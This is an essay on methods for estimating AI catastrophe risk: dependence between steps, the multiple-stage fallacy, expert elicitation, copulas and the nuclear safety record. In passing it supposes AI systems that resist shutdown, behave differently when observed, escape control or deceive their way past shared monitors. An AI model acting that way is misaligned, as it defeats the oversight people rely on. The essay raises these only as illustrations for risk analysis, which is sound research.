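Nearly every model of AI catastrophe multiplies probabilities at some point. As the toy model showed, this works if each probability is conditional on everything before it, but can give the wrong answer if the analyst multiplies marginal probabilities. The same error occurs when an expert who should have given a conditional probability gives something close to a marginal one. In both cases the model treats the variables as independent, even though nobody chose to assume this.

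*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines dependence as a property of an expert's beliefs. Two quantities may therefore be independent for one expert and dependent for another who knows of something that affects both.

### Where hidden dependence comes from

A common cause is a factor, possibly missing from the model, that raises or lowers the probability of several events together. In the toy model at the start, a race between states affected only the decision to release a dangerous system. Suppose a race also speeds up research and weakens defences, so that the probabilities of capability, release and harm are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.15 in a race and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05 under an agreement. If the two cases are equally likely, the three probabilities still average 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and multiplying those averages still gives 0.02. But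 the true probability of harm is 0.033, the average of 0.063 in a race and 0.003 under an agreement.

AI capabilities also tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a system that is good at writing malicious software and therefore probably good at helping that software avoid detection. If experts underestimate the next system's ability at one stage of an attack, they have probably underestimated it at the others.

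Attackers and defenders learn from earlier attempts. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phishing gang whose first 100 messages fail will design the next one differently, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. If five attempts each have a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 41%. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by five percentage points, the probability is 68%. What defenders learn could lower this probability.

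Feedback creates dependence across time, as when this year's incidents change next year's testing. A model that covers a single year omits this dependence, and a model that repeats the same year ten times wrongly treats each year as unaffected by the years before it.

Overlapping definitions are easier to fix. Suppose one step is "the developer loses control of the system" and another is "the system resists being shut down", each with a probability of 0.2. If the developer counts as having lost control whenever the system resists, the probability of both is 0.2, not the 0.04 obtained by multiplying them.

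The experts' errors may also be correlated, for example because they have read the same papers. If nine experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging estimates from 1.8 independent experts would. Adding more experts whose errors are equally correlated cannot raise that figure above 2.

### How much difference it makes

Take five steps, each with a marginal probability of 0.5, that all have to happen for a catastrophe. If they are independent, the probability is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. Now suppose they all depend on something outside the model, such as whether advanced AI is generally hard to control. In half of the possible worlds it is, and each step has a probability of 0.9. In the other half, each has a probability of 0.1. An expert who considers the steps one at a time will still say 0.5 for each, but the probability of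 catastrophe is

(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 0.30

This is more than nine times the independent figure. A milder split, with 0.7 in half the worlds and 0.3 in the rest, gives 0.085.

Correct conditional answers would have prevented the mistake. If the first step happens, the probability that AI is hard to control rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the remaining three have probabilities of about 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, each given that the earlier ones happen. An expert who still answers 0.5 for these steps hasn't accounted for what the first step implies about how hard AI is to control.

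The effect is even clearer with safeguards, because people add them to multiply small probabilities of failure. If four safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all four, that cause has a probability of 0.01, so the chance that all four fail is about 0.01, a hundred times higher. Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce that chance.

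In AI, all four safeguards might share the weakness of relying on the system to behave the same way under observation as it does elsewhere. Safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to show that a system is safe, have a similar problem. Some researchers have proposed giving each claim in a safety case a probability and combining them, but Touzet and colleagues warn that simple ways of doing this assume the arguments are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, but if they rest on the same test, it could be close to 10%.

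The effect is also large when someone has no idea whether the safeguards will work. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on a model in which humanity survives unless several layers of protection fail, and argues that relations between the layers make catastrophe more probable for an undecided person than it first appears. For example, if four layers share an unknown failure rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, each layer has a 0.5 probability of failing. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 5, but multiplying their probabilities as if the layers were independent gives 1 in 16.

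Dependence between experts' answers raises the question left open earlier, whether to pool before or after multiplying. One expert gives 0.9 for each of three steps and the other gives 0.1. With equal weights:

- pooling each step first: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125
- multiplying first: (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365

The second result is the better summary if one expert is broadly right about AI and the other broadly wrong, because it never combines half of one view with half of the other. Murray and colleagues multiply first in their simulations for this reason. Pooling first makes more sense if the experts know about different steps, as a computer scientist and a diplomat might.

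Pooling first doesn't always give the lower figure. If one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, pooling first gives 0.25 and multiplying first gives 0.09. The result also depends on the pooling rule. In the three-step case, a logarithmic pool of the two products is only 0.05.

Positive dependence can raise or lower risk. It makes events more likely to happen together, which raises the risk if a catastrophe requires all of them. If any one of them is enough, it lowers the risk, which is why the total for the five Delphi risks was much lower when they were assumed to occur together than when they were assumed to be independent.

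### What can be said without knowing the dependence

Marginal probabilities alone still limit the answer. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that they all happen lies between these bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The upper bound holds because all the events happening together can't be more likely than the least likely event alone. For the lower bound, the probability that all the events happen is 1 minus the probability that at least one doesn't. The probability that at least one doesn't happen is at most the sum of each event's probability of not happening, and it equals that sum if no two failures ever coincide.

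| Events | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five steps at 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Four safeguards failing at 0.1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Three steps at 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Dependence hardly matters when every step is nearly certain. With the middling probabilities that experts often give, the overall probability could fall anywhere in a wide range, so the assumption about dependence largely determines the result. If Carlsmith's six numbers were marginal probabilities, they would be compatible with any risk from 0 to 40%. They imply a risk of 5% only because he made each one conditional on the earlier premises.

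A little information about dependence narrows the range a lot. In the example with five steps, suppose an expert answers four more questions, giving each step after the first an 82% chance if the one before it happens. The probability that a step happens but the next one doesn't is then 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The first step has a probability of 0.5, and requiring each of the four later steps as well lowers the joint probability by at most 0.09, so the probability that all five happen is at least 0.5 − 4 × 0.09 = 0.14. It is at most 0.41, the probability that a given pair of neighbouring steps both happen. This range excludes the figure of 0.03 obtained by assuming independence.

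### Uncertain inputs that move together

Dependence between events is different from dependence between a model's uncertain inputs. If a Monte Carlo simulation draws each input independently, a high value for one usually comes with middling or low values for others, so their effects partly cancel out. The simulation can therefore underestimate how often extreme outcomes occur, even if the range for every input is right.

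Consider a model that multiplies four factors, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of its central estimate, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the product depends on the correlation between the logarithms:

- no correlation: within a factor of 9
- correlation of 0.5 for every pair: within a factor of 32
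- perfect correlation: within a factor of 81

If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, their product has a 5% chance of being more than 32 times its central value. If the analyst draws them independently, the chance is 0.5%. Expected damage is also nearly four times as high with the correlation, because a few very high values pull up the average.

Uncertainty about a single factor that the model omits could produce such a correlation. If AI turns out to help real criminals much more than benchmarks indicate, the number of attackers, attempts and successes and the damage could all rise together. Keeping each expert's answers together, as SaferAI does, captures this correlation only to the extent that experts disagree about the omitted factor, so it misses any error they all make.

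### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and although one outcome can't refute a 2% forecast, the reasoning had a flaw that was visible beforehand. A candidate who has survived the first four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

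Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that someone can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, for three reasons. People don't update enough when they have to assume that the earlier stages have happened. They are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 1, and they forget about routes that skip a stage. (The last of these is the problem of omitted routes that affects Carlsmith's chain.)

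Reluctance to say "almost certain" can by itself make the combined probability much too low. Someone who should give each of six stages a probability of 0.95, but says 0.8 because it sounds modest, gets a combined probability of 0.26 instead of 0.74.

Defenders of multiplication can reply that the opposite mistake is at least as common. Psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, though it can't be. Scenarios of AI takeover are detailed stories, and splitting them into stages makes people notice how many things have to go right for the AI. On this view, a low product may correct an estimate that was too high.

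Another reply is that the multiplication is valid and the fallacy lies in how people answer the questions. If an expert treats each earlier stage as a known fact when she estimates the next, the product of her answers is her probability that all the stages occur. That is correct, but it doesn't show that people can reason this way. To estimate the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, an expert has to picture a world in which companies have deployed power-seeking AI and it has already done a trillion dollars of damage. She should then reconsider how competent she thinks those companies and their governments are, which could make her more pessimistic. She should also allow for the alarm that so much damage would cause, which could make her less pessimistic.

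Accusing someone of the fallacy doesn't show that their total is too low, and critics can use the label to dismiss any long chain whose result they dislike. A fairer test is to ask the same person to estimate the same risk in fewer steps. If she gets 5% from six questions and 20% from three, her estimates contradict each other, and she can look for the step where the two versions differ. If she gets about the same answer both times, the number of stages probably isn't affecting her estimate.

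### Froolow's reanalysis of Carlsmith's argument

In 2022 Froolow, a health economist, used Carlsmith's chain to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people worried about AI believe. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone would build the AI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and covered only catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI.

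A calculation that ignored the spread of answers put the risk at 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent at random, separately for each question, and multiplied the chosen answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, and the main conclusion was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

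The argument relies on the fact that one very low probability in a chain makes the product very low, however high the others are, because no probability can exceed 1. But how often a chain contains a very low probability depends on whether the same people estimate all the probabilities in it.

Suppose a model multiplies the answers to six questions to get a risk, and on each question one respondent in five says 0.05 while the others say 0.7. If different people give the low answers each time, and the analyst draws the answers independently, 74% of the simulated chains contain at least one 0.05, which puts their risk below 1%. If the same fifth of the respondents give every low answer, and the analyst keeps each person's answers together, only 20% of the chains have a risk below 1%, and the other 80% have a risk of 12%. The claim that most worlds are low-risk therefore holds only in the first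 case, even though the distribution of answers to each question is the same in both.

Estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report provide a partial check with real data. When the Analytica model drew values for each premise separately, the typical overall estimate was much lower than the reviewers' own, though the curves it fitted may explain some of the gap. The reviewers' overall estimates also varied enormously, which would be unlikely unless some reviewers gave low answers to most questions and others gave high ones.

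Froolow acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlated answers, but reported that some early experiments suggested this objection wasn't fatal. That may be right, because correlation makes both very low and very high products more common, so the share below 3% could rise or fall. But if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, the average risk is higher than independent draws suggest.

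The choice of average is a separate problem. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which very low values pull down sharply. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 30% risk. The geometric mean is about 2%, but the probability of a catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 15%. Froolow accepts that the ordinary average of the simulated risks is perhaps around 15%, and warns readers against relying on any single figure. If the average is that high, the simulation shows that the risk is uneven across possible worlds, but not that people have overestimated it.

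Froolow's practical advice holds up better than the headline claim. If possible worlds differ so much in risk, finding out which kind we live in is very valuable. Froolow thought the best question to investigate was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to gain power, because the answers separated dangerous worlds from safe ones most clearly. If answers about different premises are strongly correlated, though, evidence about almost any premise would help, because it would also be evidence about the others.

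### Asking experts about dependence

The simplest remedy is to ask conditional questions. For uncertain quantities, Werner and colleagues describe a common version. The analyst tells the expert that one quantity has turned out to be above her median estimate, and asks for the probability that another is also above its median. An answer of 50% means that she sees no dependence. If the two quantities follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the answer should be

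1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An answer of two thirds therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and 75% to one of 0.71. The analyst can also ask directly for a rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity is high when the other is high. It runs from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the units.

Experiments on how well people judge how variables depend on each other give conflicting results. In a 2000 study by Robert Clemen and two colleagues, business students judged relationships such as those between height and weight and between the prices of different stocks. Asking for conditional probabilities was among the least consistent methods and ranked fourth of six for accuracy. In an earlier study, people did much better when they could fill in a table showing the probability of every combination.

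In another experiment, participants learned what made an invented type of rock defy gravity by testing three possible causes in a simulation. Asking how likely each cause was to produce the effect by itself, with an allowance for unlisted causes (a "leak"), gave the most accurate results, while asking directly for conditional probabilities gave the least accurate. This favours the noisy-OR rule with a leak, at least when the causes act separately.

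The way a question is asked can change whether people's answers imply a positive or negative relationship between two variables. Matthew Revie and colleagues compared five ways of asking about pairs such as male and female life expectancy, all of which were positively related in the data. When they asked people how much their uncertainty about one quantity would shrink if they learned the other, many more of the answers implied a negative relationship or none. The best method was to state a value for one quantity and ask for a range for the other.

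People also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. If an AI catastrophe happened, somebody would very likely have rushed the testing, but most rushed tests wouldn't lead to a catastrophe. People also see correlations that aren't there. Werner and colleagues found too little research to say which question wording avoids these mistakes. Most participants in the experiments judged familiar or invented relationships, so nobody knows how well the results apply to experts judging whether weak regulation and deceptive AI would occur together.

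An expert's estimates of the correlations between pairs of variables can also be inconsistent with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who says it is 0.3 has to revise at least one of the three estimates. Software can adjust her estimates to the nearest consistent set, but she may not recognise the result as her opinion.

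When experts can't judge a model's inputs at all, the analyst can ask them about an output and work backwards, a method called probabilistic inversion. Nuclear safety experts refused to put numbers on the coefficients in some of their models. In a similar case, analysts needed the coefficients of a formula for how a plume of gas spreads. They asked how wide the plume would be at various distances, then looked for joint distributions of the coefficients that reproduced the answers. Someone modelling AI misuse could likewise ask about next year's losses to fraud. More than one joint distribution will usually fit, so the analyst still needs a rule for choosing between them.

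### Copulas and extreme outcomes

A copula combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. The analyst replaces each value with its percentile, describes how the percentiles vary together, and converts them back to values. An expert can therefore give her range for each quantity first and consider dependence later.

One number such as a rank correlation usually isn't enough to choose a copula, because copulas with the same correlation can behave very differently in the extremes. The Gaussian copula is the one implied by a joint bell curve. The t copula resembles it but produces more joint extremes. Give both a correlation parameter of 0.5 (and the t copula four degrees of freedom, which makes its extremes fairly heavy), and ask how likely one quantity is to be extremely high if the other is:

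| If one quantity is in its | Gaussian: chance that the other is too | t copula: chance that the other is too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| top half | 67% | 67% |
| top 1% | 13% | 29% |
| top 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

Further into the tail, the Gaussian figure falls towards zero, while the t figure levels off at about 25%. This limit is called tail dependence. An expert's answer of "two thirds" to the question about medians fits both copulas equally well, but their figures differ fivefold in the one-in-a-thousand cases that matter for a catastrophe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks valued bundles of mortgage debt with Gaussian copulas, which assign a low probability to very many borrowers defaulting together.

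The analyst therefore has to ask about the extremes as well, although experts have even less experience of them. Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro, working on insurance, proposed a way to break the question into parts. Experts list the events that could make the first loss extremely large. For each event, they estimate how likely it is to be the cause if the first loss is extreme, and how likely it is to make the second loss extreme too.

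Suppose losses from AI-assisted hacking are extreme. An expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is a powerful new system in criminal hands and a 40% chance that it is a war. The expert puts the chance that losses from AI-assisted fraud are also extreme at 30% if the cause is the new system and 10% if it is a war, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22, or 22%. The actuaries who tried this method found it easy. It assumes that only one of the listed events is responsible at a time and that the experts haven't missed an important one.

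Werner and colleagues found little experience of building copulas from expert judgment, and most of it was in banking and insurance. Those fields have at least some records of large losses for comparison.

### Adding the common cause

The modeller can add the variable that produces a correlation instead of describing the correlation itself. In the example with five steps, a node for "AI is hard to control" would have an arrow to each step. Once the node's state is fixed, the steps are independent again, and multiplying their probabilities gives the right answer of 0.30. With the node in the model, a critic can argue that it should affect only three of the steps, and a policymaker can ask what would change its state.

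Sometimes the shared causes are too numerous to list. Nuclear engineers face this problem with backup equipment, which can fail together because of a fire, a flood, a design fault or a maintenance crew repeating the same mistake. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency core-cooling systems. An analyst who had multiplied the systems' separate failure rates would have considered this almost impossible.

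In the mid-1970s, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed covering all such causes with a single number, the beta factor. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes shared with the others. If each of n components fails with probability p, then

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that all four safeguards fail is 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or about 0.01. Engineers estimate β from failure records, and values between 1% and 10% are common. The formula assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is too pessimistic when it might disable only two of the four. Later versions add parameters for those cases.

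No comparable failure records exist for AI safeguards, and an analyst can't simply use the nuclear figures instead. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may be less independent than two pumps in different rooms. A hacker or a deceptive AI might also look for a way to get past both monitors, whereas mechanical faults and floods aren't deliberate.

### What it costs

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they consider seldom justified. They explain that modellers make it because the number of judgments about dependence grows quickly and each one is uncertain. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45, so doubling the number of parameters more than quadruples the judgments needed. Jackson and colleagues think that adding these judgments can sometimes defeat the purpose of modelling dependence.

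Even complete information about every pair of events may not determine how likely they are to all happen together. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5 and every pair is independent. The probability that all three happen could be anything from 0 to 0.25. An expert would have to give 31 probabilities to describe five yes-or-no events completely, and 1,023 to describe ten.

A common-cause node requires far fewer probabilities. With two possible states, it needs one for itself and two for each event, or 11 for five events and 21 for ten. It can't represent every kind of dependence, but it captures the kind most responsible for making long chains misleading. A shorter chain requires even fewer probabilities. Jackson and colleagues see the effort of modelling dependence as a reason to keep models small, although an expert who answers one broad question instead of three narrow ones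 has to work out the dependence in her head.

Dependence that develops over time takes the most work to model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that, instead of repeating every variable for each date, modellers could use agent-based models, which simulate individual attackers and defenders who respond to one another. They also suggest keeping the model simple and replacing it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people to keep replacing it.

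Leaving dependence out is still a judgment about it, because an analyst who multiplies the failure rates of four safeguards assumes a beta factor of exactly zero. If she instead thinks the beta factor could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the probability that all four fail lies between 0.001 and 0.03. That range is thirtyfold, but even its lower end is about ten times the 0.0001 she would have reported by assuming independence.

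## How can a model of something that has never happened be tested?

An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is accurate until the outcomes it predicts have occurred, but people build these models to prevent those outcomes. The available evidence is therefore indirect. Psychologists have studied how people estimate a quantity by breaking it into parts, and nuclear engineers have used similar models for fifty years. Analysts can also test some pieces of an AI risk model separately.

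### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Structured models assume that people judge small questions better than large ones. Early evidence supported this assumption. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave about half of 151 people a whole problem and the rest the same problem split into parts. The people given the parts did better, especially on subjects they knew little about.

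MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that this depends on the question. They asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components that multiply to give the answer. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 10 for one that is ten times too high or too low. These are the average ratios for six of the quantities, all but the wheat harvest being for the United States:

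| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting a question into parts improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four below about 4,000. MacGregor and Armstrong think this is because people have little feel for very large numbers. As an example, they cite a typing error in the 1975 paper that turned 66.5 million cards sent to a radio station into 66.5 billion. Other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.

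The size of the benefit is less certain. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined an extreme number as one with more than seven digits, then relaxed this to seven or more after reanalysing older data. The new definition added the area of the United States to the extreme numbers. Splitting reduced the error ratio by a median of about 20 when that area was included and about 7 when it was not.

Splitting failed for the Argentine immigrants because the components were no easier to estimate than the total, and the errors in them weren't independent.

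The annual damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks is large and unfamiliar, so splitting it into components should help if they are easier to estimate. They may not be, since nobody has a good count of criminal groups either. The experiment is less relevant to chains such as Carlsmith's, which multiply middling probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people may also struggle with tiny probabilities, such as the one in 100 million chance of dying of botulism next year, but they didn't test this.

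Other experiments have been less favourable to splitting an estimate into parts. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked participants for full probability distributions instead of single estimates. Splitting had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, whether the researchers or the participants chose the components. People who estimated directly tended to go too low, while those who estimated in parts tended to go too high.

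The evidence that breaking a probability into parts improves the estimate is mixed. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately and consistently when they built their answers up from conditional probabilities. In another experiment, untrained forecasters judged compound events about as well as a whole as they did in parts. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review that found few controlled comparisons of any kind. The successes it describes mostly involve extending a series of past figures, a very different task from multiplying the probabilities of several yes-or-no events.

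The same post proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, some by splitting the question into parts and some directly, spending 20 minutes on each. A commenter objected that people who have to split a question probably think harder about it. The comparison group would need to put in as much effort, or the experiment might only show that thinking harder improves forecasts.

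### The choice of parts

How a modeller divides a question can change the total probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" covers the same cases as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people generally rate the longer description as more likely. Spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

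Considering how an event could happen can make even experienced people judge it more likely. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people judged a fictional case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it.

An expert might likewise give 5% for "people lose control of AI", then 3% each for sudden escape, gradual loss of control and theft followed by escape, and 1% for anything else. If these can't happen together, her separate estimates add up to 10%. She might instead go below 5% if the questionnaire listed ways of regaining control. Long lists of alternative causes therefore tend to raise an estimate, whereas long chains of required stages may lower it. In a model that contains both, the two effects may not cancel.

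An analyst can at least check for this inconsistency by asking for the total probability as well as its parts. Correcting the inconsistency can also improve accuracy. When researchers adjusted intelligence analysts' probabilities to add up properly and then pooled them, the average error fell by 61%.

### Detailed questions or a direct one

In 2026 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether SaferAI's cyber models needed so many parts. He guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if someone described a new AI system to them and asked directly how much damage it would do in a year. They could then allow for things that the models hold fixed, such as the possibility that more criminals might join in if attacks became very profitable, or that victims might improve their defences as losses rose. Roger thought that accounting for these effects mattered more than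 getting accurate answers to narrow questions.

Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree more on the answers. Experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different attack, and a single total doesn't show which stage AI helps with most.

Roger thought agreement among experts was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but still expect different amounts of damage, they must disagree about how the parts combine. A model whose structure the organisers chose would hide that disagreement. Kryś accepted that better answers to the narrow questions might not make up for the errors from combining them, and that nobody at SaferAI had compared the two.

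This dispute is unusually easy to test, because cyberattacks do damage every year. An organiser could randomly assign experts to the detailed or the direct method for a dozen types of attack, then compare both sets of estimates with the next year's losses. SaferAI wants to try both methods and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones. The obstacle is that estimating one scenario with human experts takes about eight weeks and $10,000.

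### Missing branches

Roger's criticism is partly about what the models leave out, and people are bad at noticing omissions. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its branches included the battery, the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, with a last branch for all other problems. Experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 such failures would belong to each branch.

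Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed about 44 of the 100 failures to something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. Another group, whose tree showed only those three branches and "all other problems", should have put about 44 failures in the last branch. They put only 22 there, although they surely knew that ignitions fail. *Fault Trees* also reports that a cause seems more important when the tree shows it as two branches instead of one.

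Researchers later ran experiments to find out why. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found that the main reason is that people don't think of causes the tree leaves out. Some causes are also ambiguous, so people assign them to a branch they can see. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that knowledge of the subject helps, but even the more knowledgeable participants didn't fully adjust for the missing causes.

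Adding a branch for "other routes" to a model of AI catastrophe is worthwhile but probably not enough, because experts are likely to assign it too little probability. A modeller could measure this underestimate by hiding one of the named branches from half the experts. If the experts who see that branch give it 10 percentage points, but "other routes" is only 4 points higher among those who don't see it, the second group is underestimating the routes it wasn't shown.

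Two teams could also list scenarios separately and use the overlap to estimate how many they both missed. If one team finds 20, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The lists contain 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing from both. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. The estimate is probably too low for AI scenarios, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious ones and overlook the same obscure ones.

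### Why selected scenarios give a lower bound

A model that covers only some scenarios usually underestimates the total risk. Expected damage can't be negative, so every scenario the modeller leaves out can only add to the total. Participants in the 2026 workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current AI risk models give lower bounds for this reason. Even in cybersecurity, nobody has a test for whether a set of scenarios is large enough.

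The bound holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. Suppose nine scenarios really cause $40 million of damage a year and all the others cause $20 million. If experts estimate $80 million for the nine, the lower bound is above the true total of $60 million. Overlapping scenarios can also inflate the estimate, as when phishing leads to ransomware and the model counts the same loss under both.

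The reasoning also doesn't apply to uplift, because AI can reduce damage from some types of attack, as it did in two of SaferAI's nine models. The unmodelled scenarios could therefore include enough reductions to make the total uplift smaller than the uplift in the modelled scenarios.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear power offers the longest test of models like these. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. His team analysed two American plants and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

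In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the study's summary and its treatment of common causes. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it didn't regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

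Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human errors like these contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Its critics were right to distrust its estimate of the total risk, but it had identified an important kind of accident.

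Near misses provided another check. A 1982 study for the commission examined incidents from 1969 to 1979 that might have led to serious core damage, and estimated that such damage would occur once every 200 to 600 reactor-years. The industry's safety institute responded that this estimate was about thirty times too high. The two sides disagreed about how close the same incidents had come to causing core damage.

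Accidents themselves seem less open to interpretation, but the result depends on which ones we count. The world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years by the end of 2010. A few months later, three cores melted at Fukushima in Japan. If the rate is really one in 20,000, and melts are independent, the comparison looks like this:

| What we count | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
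| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melted cores worldwide | 0.72 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Accidents worldwide | 0.72 | 3 | 4% |
| Accidents in the US | 0.18 | 1 | 16% |

The first row counts the three Fukushima cores separately, although one tsunami caused all three to melt. The second row counts Fukushima as one accident, alongside Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Some critics would add smaller partial melts in early reactors, which would make the predictions look worse.

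The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the accident record is enough to reject the industry's estimates, even allowing for differences between countries and improvements in safety. Defenders of the models reply that the 1975 study covered American reactors and that Chernobyl had a very different design. That is a fair objection to the first two rows, but the reactors that melted at Fukushima were of an American type, similar to one of the two plants in the study, and the main cause was a kind of natural hazard that the study had given little weight. If defenders dismiss every accident as untypical after it happens, no accident record could count against the models.

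AI modellers have less to work with than Rasmussen's team, which had failure records for pumps and valves and could describe in advance most of the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate most failures of AI systems that people use in almost unlimited ways. The nuclear record gives AI modellers reason to hope they will find neglected dangers, but very little reason to trust their estimates of total risk.

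### When the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the possibility that it isn't. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the probability at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

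P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

The total is about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw. If the modellers refined their own figure to one in a hundred million, the total would still be about ten in a million.

Retraction rates help show whether 1% is a reasonable chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. They treat such rates as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted.

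They distinguish between flaws in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are adequate and the calculations are correct. In an estimate of the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is the physics of gravity, and the model includes the positions and speeds of the relevant bodies. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculations have a 95% chance of being correct, then the whole argument has only about an 85% chance of being sound.

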